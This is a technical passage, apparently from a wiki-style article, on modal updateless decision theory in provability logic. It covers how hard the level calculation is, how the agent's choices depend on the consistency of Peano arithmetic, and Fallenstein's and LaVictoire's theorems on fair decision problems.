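Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that evaluates pairs of modal agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Bárász and colleagues used it to check the results in their paper. When Fallenstein wrote *A primer on provability logic*, it was not clear whether the technique would carry over to UDT. In February 2015, Fallenstein and Soares used Haskell to extend the program to modal UDT. The agent took only a few lines of code. It has one loop over outcomes, one over actions, and a test for provability in PA+ℓ, where the user chooses ℓ.

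One of the first problems Fallenstein and Soares tried was Newcomb's problem with an Omega that searches for proofs in PA. The program calculated that modal UDT would take whatever action was its default. They had previously derived a different answer on a whiteboard and thought they had proved it. After seeing this result, they rechecked the proof, found an error, and obtained a corrected proof that matched the program's answer. Fallenstein warned that they had written the code quickly and could not guarantee that it was correct. The hand calculation in the first table above gives the same result. The second table shows that, for an agent that uses PA, the result depends on asking about one box first.

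### How hard the calculation is

Calculating the levels takes only polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. This is consistent with GL being PSPACE-complete because the two results concern different sets of formulas. Pakhomov (2013) reports in *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic* that deciding whether GL proves a formula is already PSPACE-complete for formulas with a single variable, but takes polynomial time for formulas without variables.

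The number of steps is at most polynomial in the length of the formula. For example, a formula of 1,000 symbols contains fewer than 1,000 boxes, so it needs at most 1,000 levels. At each level we evaluate each part of the formula once, using only the values from the level before, so the whole calculation takes at most about a million small steps.

A variable adds a lot of work because the levels no longer form a single line. To show that GL doesn't prove a formula, one needs a finite tree, like those in Solovay's proof, with the formula false at the root. Arbital's *Provability logic* defines the rank of a point as the length of the longest chain of points above it. Without variables, points of the same rank agree on every formula, so the tree reduces to a line whose levels are the ranks. But a variable p may be true at one point and false at another of the same rank, so some formulas fail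 only in trees that branch. One of them is □(□p → q) ∨ □(q ∧ □q → p), which is true at every point on any line.

Some modal logics are just as hard to decide without variables. Bou and Joosten (2011), in *The closed fragment of IL is PSPACE hard*, contrast GL with the basic modal logic K, which has the distribution axiom but not Löb's, and with K4, which adds □X → □□X to K. Both K and K4 are PSPACE-complete with or without variables, and reducing the trees to a line requires Löb's axiom, which neither logic has.

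Modal UDT on a fully specified problem belongs to the easy case. The equations determine the values of letters such as A_1 and U_1 at each level, so we don't have to guess them. With m actions and n outcomes, the agent contributes m × n boxes and the universe adds its own. It is best not to write out the agent's formulas in full, because eight questions already have 256 possible patterns of answers. Only one pattern occurs at each level, so we can run the agent's search on that one. The rapid growth in the number of policies is harder to avoid, since each policy counts as an action.

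Variables are needed again when a question covers many problems at once. For example, checking that a list of formulas is a decision problem requires showing that GL proves that exactly one of them is true, whatever sentences fill the action slots. *Some observations on the FGH theorem* (2021) gives a bound on the height of the trees that such a check must consider. The bound depends only on the formula, but a tree can still have exponentially many points.

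*Optimizing Proof-Search via Linearization for Gödel-Löb Logic with Tree-Hypersequents* (Lyon and Taher, 2026) gives an algorithm that avoids storing such a tree. It follows one branch at a time and returns only yes or no, so it needs only polynomial memory. An earlier procedure by Maggesi and Perini Brogi also produced a counterexample for any unprovable formula, and it could need exponential memory.

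The series PA+n needs only the ordinary box, but other ways of strengthening PA need their own boxes. Pakhomov studies a logic with an infinite series of provability notions, each stronger than the one before. Deciding whether a variable-free formula is provable in this logic is PSPACE-complete, but it still takes only polynomial time if the number of provability notions is fixed.

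## What the method assumes about the consistency of arithmetic

When the oracle answers yes, modal UDT learns that PA proves an implication A_i → U_j, but not that the implication is true. Its code never uses the truth of the implication, so the agent would follow the same rule even if PA proved false statements. An outside observer who wants to show that the agent chooses well must assume that PA is sound to infer from "PA proves A_i → U_j" that the agent will get outcome j.

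PA cannot take this step itself, because by Löb's theorem it proves □X → X only when it also proves X. So whenever the oracle answers no, PA cannot prove that a yes would have been reliable. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes the same distinction when it explains that the hypothesis of Löb's theorem concerns PA's proofs about itself and "not merely what we believe about PA from outside".

### When the best action comes last

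Consistency matters even in a universe with no predictor and no mention of proofs. Suppose the agent has m actions and only the last one leads to the best outcome, outcome 1. The agent goes through the actions in order, looking for a PA proof that the action leads to outcome 1. For every action i before the last, A_i → U_1 is equivalent to ¬A_i, so the agent is checking whether PA proves ¬A_i. For the last action the implication is trivially provable, so the search stops there at the latest.

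With two actions, this is the five-and-ten problem with taking the $5 bill listed first. The statement "the agent takes the better action" is equivalent to Con(PA), as it is in Newcomb's problem with two-boxing listed first, so PA cannot prove it.

Longer lists require more. Evaluating the formulas level by level gives this pattern:

- At level 0 every answer is yes, so the agent takes action 1.
- At level 1 the answer about action 1 is no, because the agent took that action at level 0. It did not take action 2 there, so the answer about action 2 is yes, and the agent takes it.
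- Each further level rules out one more action. From level m − 1 on, the agent takes action m.

The sentence "the agent takes action m" is thus false at levels 0 to m − 2 and true from level m − 1 on, so it is equivalent to ¬□ᵐ⁻¹⊥. PA+(m−1) is the first theory in the series that proves it. For a list of ten actions, that theory is PA+9.

PA proves A_m → U_1 in a line or two. The strong assumption is needed for the m − 1 earlier questions, all of which the oracle has to answer with no. If the best action is in position k instead, the sentence is ¬□ᵏ⁻¹⊥. For k = 1 this is ¬⊥, and PA proves that the agent takes the best action, as in the example that opens *From halting oracles to modal logic*. Putting the best action first would remove the dependence on consistency, but it would require already knowing which action is best.

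If PA were inconsistent, the oracle would answer yes to the first question in any universe, and the agent would always take its first action.

### A consistent theory that misleads the agent

The consistency of PA is enough for the right choice when there are two actions, but not when there are three. Let T be PA with the added axiom ¬Con(PA). This theory is consistent but unsound, and it makes Slepnev's 2011 agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. For each number, T proves that the number does not encode a PA proof of 0 = 1, but T also proves that some number does.

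Let actions 1 and 2 pay $5 and action 3 pay $10, and let both the agent and its oracle use T in place of PA.

1. T proves that PA is inconsistent. Since T contains all of PA's axioms, T also proves that T is inconsistent and hence that T proves everything.
2. T therefore proves that the oracle answers yes to the first question and that the agent takes action 1.
3. It follows that T proves the agent does not take action 2. This gives a spurious proof that action 2 pays $10.
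4. In reality T is consistent, so it does not also prove that action 1 pays $10. That would contradict step 2, because action 1 pays $5.
5. The oracle correctly answers no about action 1 and yes about action 2. The agent takes action 2 and gets $5.

The spurious proof does harm here because T proves the false statement "the agent takes action 1". In a sound theory, the agent would make the premise of the proved implication true and collect the $10.

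| Level | Agent using PA | Agent using T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1 | action 1 |
| 1 | action 2 | action 2 |
| 2 and above | action 3 | action 2 |

T proves a variable-free modal formula if and only if the formula is true at level 0, so the oracle's answers about T stop changing after level 1. This agent never gets past action 2, however long the list is. It still chooses correctly when the best action is in position 1 or 2.

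Some false axioms cause errors only on longer lists of actions. An agent whose theory is PA plus "PA+1 is inconsistent" chooses correctly from the list of three actions, but when there are four actions and the best is last, it chooses the third.

Saitou and Noguchi's computer-checked proof of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem also assumes more than consistency. Consistency is enough to show that a theory doesn't prove its Gödel sentence, but their argument that the theory doesn't refute the sentence uses Kreisel's condition. This condition says that if a theory proves that it proves X, then it does prove X. T violates it, because T proves that it proves 0 = 1 but doesn't prove 0 = 1. T also refutes its own Gödel sentence, which is equivalent to the consistency of T. The agent using T fails for the same reason, since T proves that the oracle will give a yes answer that it never gives.

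### How much soundness the guarantee needs

Modal UDT guarantees that if PA proves that some action leads to outcome j, the agent gets outcome j or a better one. The proof assumed that PA is sound, but a weaker assumption is enough.

The guarantee holds for all universes that consist of modal formulas if and only if every theory PA+n is consistent. If every PA+n is consistent, the values that persist in the level calculation are the true ones. Otherwise, let n be the smallest number for which PA+n is inconsistent. The true values are then those at level n, and an agent with n + 2 actions, of which only the last is best, takes action n + 1, even though PA proves that the last action leads to outcome 1.

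The guarantee assumes that PA+n is consistent for every n, which is the same as assuming that PA+ω is consistent. No PA+n therefore proves the guarantee for all modal problems at once, but for any single problem, some PA+n proves what the agent does and what outcome it gets.

For universes given as programs, the observer has to assume somewhat more. The agent always returns exactly one action, so A_i → U_j means "either the agent returns some other action, or the universe returns outcome j". This says that one of two programs, both of which may consult the oracle, halts with a certain result. The observer only has to assume that PA never proves a false statement of this kind. PA's theorems of more complicated kinds could be false without affecting the agent.

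An observer who distrusts PA can choose a weaker theory, since GL also fits weaker theories that prove no false existence claims of the simplest kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is enough for such a theory to have induction for formulas whose quantifiers are all bounded, as in "for every y up to 100", and to prove that 2ˣ exists for every x. If every box refers to this weaker theory, the level tables stay the same, but the weaker theory may fail to prove what an action leads to in a universe that runs a complicated program.

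### Doubts about arithmetic

Few mathematicians doubt that PA is sound. The usual argument is that its axioms are true of the natural numbers and logical rules preserve truth, so its theorems are true as well. Chow (2018), in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, notes that ZFC set theory can formalise this argument and that much weaker axioms also suffice. He concludes that the consistency of PA more than meets the normal standard for a settled question. Because the argument shows that PA's theorems are true, it also implies that every PA+n is consistent, which modal UDT needs for longer lists.

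Some serious mathematicians have doubted that PA is consistent. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, said in a 2010 lecture that he suspected someone might one day find a contradiction in it. Nelson (2015), in *Inconsistency of Primitive Recursive Arithmetic*, objected that nobody had proved PA's consistency "by any means that all mathematicians accept". In 2011 he had announced a proof that PA is inconsistent, but he withdrew the claim after Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao independently found a fatal error in the proof. He still called the question open.

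A sceptic can object that the usual argument assumes too much, namely that every sentence of arithmetic is definitely true or false of the natural numbers, however many layers of "for every" and "there is" it contains. Gerhard Gentzen's consistency proof from the 1930s avoids this assumption. Apart from very cautious reasoning about finite objects, it needs one principle about nested lists, which are finite lists whose entries are again such lists. The principle is that, under a suitable ordering of certain nested lists, if a program outputs a sequence of them that never goes up, the sequence eventually stops changing. PA can prove individual cases of this principle but not the whole principle.

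Voevodsky did not find Gentzen's proof convincing either. Chow could make sense of the objection only as a demand that a consistency proof use a strictly weaker system than the one it is about. Gödel's theorem rules that out in general, so the demand would reject all consistency proofs and is no special reason to doubt PA. Chow adds that doubts about a theory would hardly go away if the theory proved its own consistency, since an inconsistent theory can do that too. Such a proof would therefore not make an agent that uses the theory more trustworthy.

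*The Price of Mathematical Scepticism* (2021) argues that anyone who accepts the idea of an arbitrary natural number is committed to a definite truth value for every arithmetical statement, and so to the truth and consistency of PA. Someone who doubts PA's consistency therefore has to give up that idea. Finitists already reject it, and they have to doubt PA's consistency unless they accept Gentzen's principle or something comparable.

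The oracle's answers concern only statements such as "no number encodes a proof of X", so it would suit modal UDT to grant truth values to these alone and stay neutral about the rest of arithmetic. But *The Price of Mathematical Scepticism* rejects this kind of compromise, which accepts that such statements have truth values but doubts that the twin prime conjecture is definitely true or false.

Assuming that PA is sound is about as safe as relying on ordinary mathematics. A greater practical difficulty for modal UDT is that the agent can't use this assumption, although the observer can.

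### A payoff that depends on Con(PA)

Consider a universe that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it is not:

- U_1, the reward: (A_1 ∧ ¬□⊥) ∨ (A_2 ∧ □⊥)
- U_2, no reward: (A_1 ∧ □⊥) ∨ (A_2 ∧ ¬□⊥)

Anyone who trusts PA would take action 1. For an agent that uses PA and asks about action 1 before action 2, the levels are:

| Level | Is PA consistent? | First implication with a yes | Agent takes | Reward |
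|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | A_1 → U_1 | action 1 | no |
| 1 | yes | A_2 → U_1 | action 2 | no |
| 2 | yes | A_1 → U_2 | action 1 | yes |
| 3 and above | yes | A_2 → U_2 | action 2 | no |

The agent takes action 2 and loses, whatever its default action is, because A_2 → U_2 is true at every level and PA therefore proves it. Fallenstein, who mentioned this problem in passing, wrote instead that modal UDT could not prove any implication from an action to an outcome and would take its default action, which might be the bad action 2.

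This also follows without the table. If PA is inconsistent, the agent takes action 1, because the oracle returns yes for every query. So if the agent takes action 2, PA is consistent, and action 2 then earns nothing. PA can prove this, but it cannot prove any definite outcome for action 1. The agent therefore takes action 2, the only action whose outcome PA can prove, although that outcome is the worst on the list.

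*Third-person counterfactuals* says that an action has "ambiguous counterfactuals" if PA proves no single outcome for it. Action 1 is an example here, since it loses at level 0 and wins at level 2. This does not violate the guarantee, because PA proves nothing better than outcome 2 for either action.

The result depends on the order in which the agent asks about its actions, although that order was supposed to be arbitrary. Suppose the universe is the same as before, but the agent asks about action 2 first. It would then take action 2 if PA were inconsistent, so PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, PA is consistent and action 1 earns the reward. The agent finds this proof, takes action 1 and gets the reward.

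The order in which modal UDT checks actions matters in the same way when there is a safe alternative. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, while action 2 always pays 5. The agent in this example takes action 1 if PA proves that doing so yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2. If PA is inconsistent, it proves every statement, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 0. PA can prove that the agent takes action 1 only if PA is inconsistent, so it proves that action 1 yields 0, and the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Modal UDT also gets 5 if it checks action 1 first, but it gets 10 if it checks action 2 first.

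In both problems, the agent would take whichever action comes first if PA were inconsistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so a proof in PA about what follows from the first action has to cover the inconsistent case, though a proof about the second action does not always have to.

An agent that searches for lower bounds, as Demski suggested, gets the reward in the Con(PA) problem whichever action it considers first. But if it considers action 1 first, it succeeds only by luck. It finds no proof that either action earns the reward, then takes action 1 because PA proves that the outcome of action 1 is at least as good as the worst one.

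A true extra axiom solves the problem more directly. PA+1 includes Con(PA), so it proves A_1 → U_1, and an agent that uses PA+1 takes action 1 and wins whichever action it asks about first. T, whose extra axiom is false, proves that action 2 earns the reward, so an agent that uses T and asks about action 1 first takes action 2 and gets nothing. PA+1 has the same weakness as PA if the reward depends on the consistency of PA+1 instead. In that case, an agent that uses PA+1 and asks about action 1 first takes action 2 and loses, while an agent that uses PA+2 wins.

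## Fair decision problems and the optimality theorem

Switching from PA to PA+1 let the agent win a reward that depended on Con(PA), but the stronger agent failed when the reward depended on the consistency of PA+1. In November 2014, Fallenstein proved two theorems that generalize this pattern. First, every modal decision theory, including every version of modal UDT, misses the best outcome on some fair problem where a simple rival gets it. Second, for every fair problem, there is a true axiom that can be added to PA so that modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent can get on that problem.

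### When only the action matters

A theorem about optimal choice has to exclude some problems, because anyone can write a universe that gives one kind of agent a lower reward whatever it does. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, posted by the LessWrong user drnickbone in 2012, gives an example named Discrimination. Omega leaves the second box empty if the player runs timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's forerunner of UDT, and otherwise puts $1,000,000 in it. A TDT agent cannot get the million by choosing differently. In a fair problem, the reward depends only on the agent's choice, not on how the agent arrived at it.

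Fallenstein's formal version of fairness is a condition on the formulas P_1, …, P_n of a decision problem. The problem is provably extensional if GL proves

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

Here a ↔ b is short for (a_1 ↔ b_1) ∧ … ∧ (a_m ↔ b_m), and P(a) ↔ P(b) is the corresponding conjunction over all n outcomes. So two agents that take the same action get the same outcome, however different they are otherwise.

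The condition applies whenever two agents in fact do the same thing, even if PA cannot prove that they do. It therefore does not follow from the rule for swapping equivalent formulas, which requires PA to prove the equivalence. Consider a universe where the agent gets paid if □a_1 holds. An agent with A_1 = ⊤ gets paid. An agent with A_1 = ¬□⊥ also takes action 1, but PA cannot prove that it does, so it gets nothing. This universe is not extensional, and neither is Newcomb's problem with an Omega that searches for proofs.

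If all the action variables are outside boxes, the condition is a tautology and GL proves it. This is true of the ordinary Newcomb's problem. It is also true of the problem that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it isn't, because its boxes contain no action variables.

Extensionality reduces a problem to a simple list. Let P_j(i) be the formula P_j with ⊤ in the slot for action i and ⊥ in all the others. It has no variables left, and it means that action i leads to outcome j. An agent that takes action i has A_i true and every other A_k false, so the condition gives, for any agent:

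A_i → (U_j ↔ P_j(i))

GL proves this formula. Each action i therefore has one true outcome, f(i), which is the same for every agent, and no agent can do better than the best of f(1), …, f(m). But PA cannot always prove what that outcome is. In the Con(PA) problem, P_1(1) is equivalent to Con(PA), so f(1) = 1 is true but unprovable in PA. Benson-Tilsen's "behavioral" universes met much the same fairness condition, but he also assumed that PA proves the true payoff of every action. Fallenstein's definition drops that assumption.

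### A fair problem that each theory loses

*Problematic Problems for TDT* first described the trouble with fairness as a standard, using an informal example. Omega announces that it has simulated a TDT agent facing the same problem. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds $1,000,000 if the simulated agent took only box B, and nothing if it took both boxes. A TDT agent reasons that its decision is linked to the simulated one, so it takes only box B and gets $1,000,000. Any other agent can work out that the simulated agent took only box B, so it can take both boxes and get $1,001,000. If box A holds nearly $1,000,000, the other agents get almost twice as much as the TDT agent. Yet the problem is fair, because the boxes have the same contents for every player.

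*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse 2021) gives a version that works against any theory, here called XDT. A player may take either a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. The opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it, and otherwise contains $2,000. If XDT recommends the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, while a player who does the opposite gets $2,000. If XDT recommends the opaque box, its followers get nothing, while a player who does the opposite gets $1,000. If XDT permits both, the opaque box is again empty, and always taking the transparent box does at least as well as following XDT and sometimes better. When modal UDT takes the place of XDT, the level calculation shows that the agent takes the transparent box and gets $1,000, whichever box it checks first.

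Fallenstein turned the argument into a theorem by building what he called an "evil" problem for each modal decision theory T with at least two actions and two outcomes. The universe works out what T would do on this very problem and pays the best outcome to anyone who does something else. An agent that acts like T gets the second best. The construction has to handle a circle, because T's action depends on the problem and the problem depends on T's action:

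1. Let b_1, …, b_m stand for T's action, and let a_1, …, a_m stand for the action of whichever agent is playing. Define F_1(a, b) as ¬(a ↔ b), define F_2(a, b) as a ↔ b, and make every further F_j equal to ⊥.
2. Suppose that T itself is playing, so that a and b are the same. T's action B must then satisfy B_i ↔ T_i(F(B, B)) for every i. T mentions its universe only inside boxes, so every B on the right is inside a box, and the fixed point theorem supplies a solution without variables.
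3. Put this solution into the slots for b and leave the slots for a open. The problem is P(a) = F(a, B).
4. When T plays P, its action must satisfy A_i ↔ T_i(F(A, B)). B satisfies this equation, and solutions are unique up to provable equivalence, so T's action is B. It matches itself and gets outcome 2.

The variables a_1, …, a_m appear only outside boxes, so P is provably extensional.

This circularity is easy to resolve. F_1(B, B) is a contradiction and F_2(B, B) is a tautology, so B is what T does in a universe where outcome 2 occurs no matter what. We can calculate B first and then write it into P.

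A rival can beat T by taking action 2 if B_1 is true and action 1 if it is false. GL proves that this rival always acts differently from T, so GL also proves that it gets the best outcome. Therefore, no modal decision theory does as well as possible on every fair problem. The argument works for any T, so this limitation is not specific to modal UDT.

### The optimality theorem

The day after presenting these problems, Fallenstein posted a positive result. For every provably extensional problem, there is a true variable-free modal formula φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA + φ, gets the best outcome any agent can get on that problem. Fallenstein, Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had already proved a more complicated version, for agents that search only proofs up to a certain length, when Easwaran visited MIRI for two days earlier that year.

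The simplest choice of φ is the true list of outcomes, written as one formula:

φ = P_f(1)(1) ∧ P_f(2)(2) ∧ … ∧ P_f(m)(m)

The agent is the same as before, except that it checks whether PA + φ proves A_i → U_j. In modal terms, □(φ → (A_i → U_j)) replaces □(A_i → U_j), so the agent is still a modal decision theory.

1. For every action i, GL proves A_i → (U_f(i) ↔ P_f(i)(i)). Since φ includes P_f(i)(i), PA + φ proves A_i → U_f(i).
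2. Let j* be the best outcome on the list and i* the first action that leads to it. By step 1, the search stops at the question about i* and j* at the latest.
3. Suppose it stopped earlier, at a question about action i and outcome j. The agent would then take action i. PA is sound and φ is true, so PA + φ is sound as well, and the agent would get outcome j. That means f(i) = j.
4. If j were better than j*, then j* would not be the best outcome on the list. If j were equal to j*, then i would come before i*, and i* would not be the first action that leads to j*. Neither is possible, so the agent takes i* and gets j*.

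In the Con(PA) problem, action 1 wins and action 2 loses, and each half of φ is equivalent to Con(PA). So PA + φ is PA+1, the theory the agent used to solve the problem in the previous section.

Step 3 is why φ has to be true. If φ were false, the agent could prove that an action leads to a very good outcome, take that action, and get a different outcome, as the agent whose theory included ¬Con(PA) did.

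This proof may seem unsatisfying, because whoever chooses the axiom φ has already worked out what every action leads to and could have told the agent directly which action to take. Two improvements soon followed, and both make the axiom look less like the answer to the decision problem.

### Doing at least as well as a rival

Paul Christiano suggested comparing modal UDT with a single competitor, and Fallenstein wrote the detailed proof. Let T be any modal decision theory and P any provably extensional problem. Suppose φ is true and PA + φ proves which action T takes on P and which outcome it gets. Then modal UDT using PA + φ gets an outcome on P at least as good as T's.

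Suppose T takes action i and gets outcome j. PA + φ proves both facts, and because the problem is extensional, it also proves P_j(i), that action i leads to outcome j for any agent. So PA + φ proves A_i → U_j for the UDT agent, which therefore takes action i and gets outcome j unless it has already found an action with an outcome at least as good. This argument requires no proofs about the other actions. The earlier theorem is the special case where T is the program that always takes the best action.

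The agent does need to know which action the rival takes, as well as how the rival fares. Against modal UDT using PA, the rival in the "evil" problem provably gets the best outcome, but PA cannot prove which action earns it. In terms of the search, PA proves that some action wins and proves of neither action that it is the one. (The weakness is the same one that made the agent prefer $1 to an option worth at least $50, except that lower bounds on the payoff won't help here.)

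### Consistency axioms are enough

Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found that the axiom doesn't have to mention the problem. For every provably extensional problem, there is some n such that modal UDT gets the best possible outcome using PA+n, which adds only the axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ to PA.

This is because every true modal formula without variables has a proof in some PA+n, as the level calculation showed. The list φ is such a formula, so some PA+n proves it and therefore proves A_i → U_f(i) for every action. The rest of the optimality proof is unchanged. Every stronger theory in the series also proves φ, so it works too. If the formulas in the list contain b different boxes in total, their truth values stop changing by level b, so n = b is enough. The same simplification applies to the comparison with a rival, since the rival's action and outcome on P are also sentences without variables.

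Patrick LaVictoire thought the theorem behind this simplification was unpublished folklore when he described it, but someone later found it in Boolos's book. Fallenstein also checked that the optimality result holds for versions of modal UDT that play chicken explicitly.

The regularity of variable-free formulas is special to GL. *On the share of closed IL formulas which are also in GL* (Čačić and Kovač, 2013) studies a basic logic of interpretability, which has a symbol for one theory interpreting another. Some of its variable-free formulas have no equivalent in GL, although nearly 94% of long formulas in its smallest alphabet do. If universes could be defined in a richer language like this one, the normal form theorem for GL would no longer guarantee that a consistency axiom is enough.

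### One case by levels

This example uses modal UDT with PA, two actions and two outcomes, and the agent asks about action 1 first. On the problem built against it, the agent can only get outcome 2, and PA can prove this. So A_1 → U_1 is equivalent to ¬A_1, A_2 → U_1 is equivalent to ¬A_2, and A_1 → U_2 is provable. At level 0 every answer is yes, so the agent takes action 1. At level 1 PA no longer refutes action 1 but still refutes action 2, so the agent takes action 2. From level 2 on, PA refutes neither action, so the agent reaches its third question, whether A_1 → U_2 is provable, and takes action 1.

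Now let modal UDT using PA+1 play the same problem, with the same order of questions. At each level, it gets outcome 1 if its action differs from the PA agent's.

| Level | Agent using PA takes | Agent using PA+1 takes | Agent using PA+1 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1 | action 1 | outcome 2 |
| 1 | action 2 | action 1 | outcome 1 |
| 2 | action 1 | action 1 | outcome 2 |
| 3 and above | action 1 | action 2 | outcome 1 |

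Provability in PA+1 ignores level 0, so at levels 0 and 1 the stronger agent still finds every statement provable and takes action 1. This happens to win at level 1, so at level 2 A_1 → U_1 is still provable and the stronger agent takes action 1 again. This time the PA agent takes the same action, and the stronger agent loses. From level 3 on, A_1 → U_1 is no longer provable because it failed at level 2, while A_2 → U_1 has not failed at any level that counts. The stronger agent therefore takes action 2 and wins, while the PA agent takes action 1 and loses.

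PA+1 is barely strong enough for this. It can't prove that action 2 is the winning action in general, because at level 1 the winner is action 1. It proves A_2 → U_1 only because the agent doesn't take action 2 at that level. If the PA+1 agent checks action 2 first on the same problem, it takes action 1 and loses. PA+2 proves what both actions lead to, so an agent using PA+2 wins whichever action it checks first.

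There is also a problem built against the PA+1 agent. The agent takes action 1 at levels 0 and 1, action 2 at level 2, and action 1 from level 3 on, and it gets outcome 2 at every level. An agent using PA+2 takes action 2 on this problem and wins. If all the agents check action 1 first, the calculation shows that PA+k wins on the problem built against PA+n exactly when k is greater than n.

Action 2 wins on all of these problems, so a program that always takes action 2 beats the whole series of agents on them. But the same program would take the $5 if the $10 bill were listed first.

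### "For every" and "there is"

One theorem shows that every version of modal UDT loses on some problem, and the other shows that every fair problem has a version that wins on it. So for every fair problem there is an n for which PA+n is strong enough, but no single n is strong enough for all fair problems, just as there is no largest whole number. The two theorems are compatible because each "evil" problem is built after the axiom has been chosen, while the axiom that solves a problem may depend on the problem.

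No true φ lets PA + φ prove what modal UDT using PA + φ does on the problem built against it. If one did, PA + φ would also refute all the other actions. An agent whose sound theory refutes an action always gets the best outcome on the list, but this agent gets the second best.

PA+ω combines the consistency axioms of every PA+n. It is sound, and it proves every true variable-free modal formula, including the list φ for each fair modal problem. By the same argument as before, an agent that runs modal UDT's search with PA+ω therefore gets the best possible outcome on all provably extensional modal problems. This doesn't refute the negative theorem, because the ordinary box cannot express provability in PA+ω, so the agent is not a modal decision theory as defined here. The universe built against this agent isn't a modal decision problem either, but it can be written as a program with a suitable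 oracle, and the agent loses in it.

### Whether the rival chooses better

Christiano objected that the "evil" problems rely on "a computational trick". Suppose UDT competes with a causal decision theorist in a universe that depends on UDT's decision. To find the winning action by reasoning, the causal decision theorist has to work out what UDT does, which takes strictly longer than UDT's own deliberation. Its advantage is then unsurprising, just as an agent with eleven years to think may outdo one with ten. On this view, the rival knows something that UDT doesn't, but that doesn't make it wiser. The constant program that always takes action 2 wins without reasoning, but only by luck.

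Christiano therefore proposed a weaker standard, under which UDT should match a competitor once it learns what the competitor decides. He then added a variant of Newcomb's problem that is a problem even for this standard. Omega fills the box if UDT would take one box after learning that the causal decision theorist takes both. UDT can get $1,000,000 by taking one box, while the causal decision theorist takes both and gets $1,001,000. The modal theorem avoids this case because it also requires a proof of the competitor's outcome. If the theory proved that the competitor gets $1,001,000, the agent would conclude that the box is full and take both boxes too. The box would then be empty, so a sound theory contains no such proof.

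Choosing at random doesn't always let an agent escape such problems. Christiano pointed out that the universe can't match an agent's choice if it can't observe the agent's randomness. But *Problematic Problems for TDT* also describes a problem with ten boxes, in which Omega puts $1,000,000 in the box that a simulated TDT agent is least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered one if there is a tie. The TDT agent's best policy is to take each box with equal probability, which gives it a 10% chance of finding the money. Omega then puts the money in box 1, where any other agent can collect it.

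Some readers of that post thought that a TDT agent with an extra comment in its source code could safely take both boxes, because it would know that Omega had simulated a different program. Others replied that agents that treat such a difference as important might stop cooperating with near copies of themselves in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Modal UDT can't exploit the extra comment, because PA proves that the altered program satisfies the same equations as the original and, by uniqueness, that both take the same action.

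Another reader proposed a more even-handed version of the problem. Omega flips a coin to decide whether to simulate a TDT agent or a causal decision theorist, then fills box B if the simulated agent took one box. The TDT agent takes one box and averages $500,000, while the causal decision theorist takes both and averages $501,000. If the TDT agent also took both boxes, each would get only $1,000. So the most that one agent can get may be less than the most that any agent can get, even if Omega treats the two theories alike.

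Skalse considers whether the two players face the same problem. Their surroundings and observations are identical, but if each knows which theory it follows, they assign different probabilities to an action's outcomes. Someone who counts problems as the same only if the players' beliefs match can dismiss the counterexample, but must also give up some comparisons in Newcomb's problem, because a causal and an evidential decision theorist who can each predict their own choice also expect different things in the opaque box. Skalse also considers the reply that XDT is right to take the transparent box, since its followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. But the rival's choice of the opaque box seems right too, so the rational action would depend on which theory the player follows.

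Fallenstein's definition of fairness leaves out the players' beliefs. The optimality theorem concerns whether another agent would have done better in the same universe. *Third-person counterfactuals* points out that this differs from whether the same agent would have done better with another action.

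## Predictors and opponents that reason by proof

The optimality theorem applies to universes that run the agent and determine the outcome from its action. Many decision problems instead contain a predictor of the agent. If the predictor searches for proofs, the universe's formulas contain □A_1 where they would otherwise contain A_1. Such universes are generally not extensional, so the proof that modal UDT is optimal no longer applies. Patrick LaVictoire showed that the theorem itself fails for a pair of very simple universes, an example he worked out with Marcello Herreshoff.

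### Two universes that no theory can win together

Each universe offers two actions and either pays a reward (U_1) or doesn't (U_2).

- Universe 1 pays exactly if PA proves that the agent takes action 1: U_1 ↔ □A_1.
- Universe 2 pays exactly if PA proves that the agent takes action 2: U_1 ↔ □A_2.

The program "return 1" wins in universe 1, and "return 2" wins in universe 2. Both programs count as modal decision theories, but LaVictoire's theorem shows that no single modal decision theory wins in both universes.

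1. T mentions its universe only inside boxes, and at level 0 every box is true, whatever it contains. So at level 0, T takes the same action in both universes.
2. To win in universe 1, T must provably take action 1 there. PA proves only what is true at every level, so T must take action 1 at level 0.
3. To win in universe 2, T must take action 2 at level 0, for the same reason.
4. T cannot do both.

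LaVictoire's own proof uses Gödel's theorem instead of levels. PA proves that if PA is inconsistent, T takes the same action in both universes. If PA also proved that T takes action 1 in universe 1 and action 2 in universe 2, it would therefore prove its own consistency.

Each "evil" problem targets one theory, and modal UDT can solve it with a stronger axiom. LaVictoire's two universes are the same for every modal decision theory, and each one fails in at least one of the two universes. Extra axioms don't help, because "PA+n proves X" is also true at level 0 for every n and X.

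Modal UDT wins in universe 1 if it asks about action 1 before action 2. At level 0 it takes action 1 and gets the reward, so A_1 → U_1 is still provable at level 1, where the same thing happens, and so on at every level. In universe 2, the same agent goes through these stages:

| Level | First implication with a yes | Agent takes | □A_2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A_1 → U_1 | action 1 | true | yes |
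| 1 | A_1 → U_1 | action 1 | false | no |
| 2 | A_2 → U_1 | action 2 | false | no |
| 3 and above | A_2 → U_2 | action 2 | false | no |

Modal UDT and the program "return 2" both end up taking action 2, but only the program gets the reward. PA cannot prove that modal UDT takes action 2, because modal UDT takes action 1 at levels 0 and 1. PA+2 can prove it, but the reward in universe 2 requires a proof in PA. An agent that considers action 2 first wins in universe 2 but loses in universe 1.

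### Predictors that use a stronger theory

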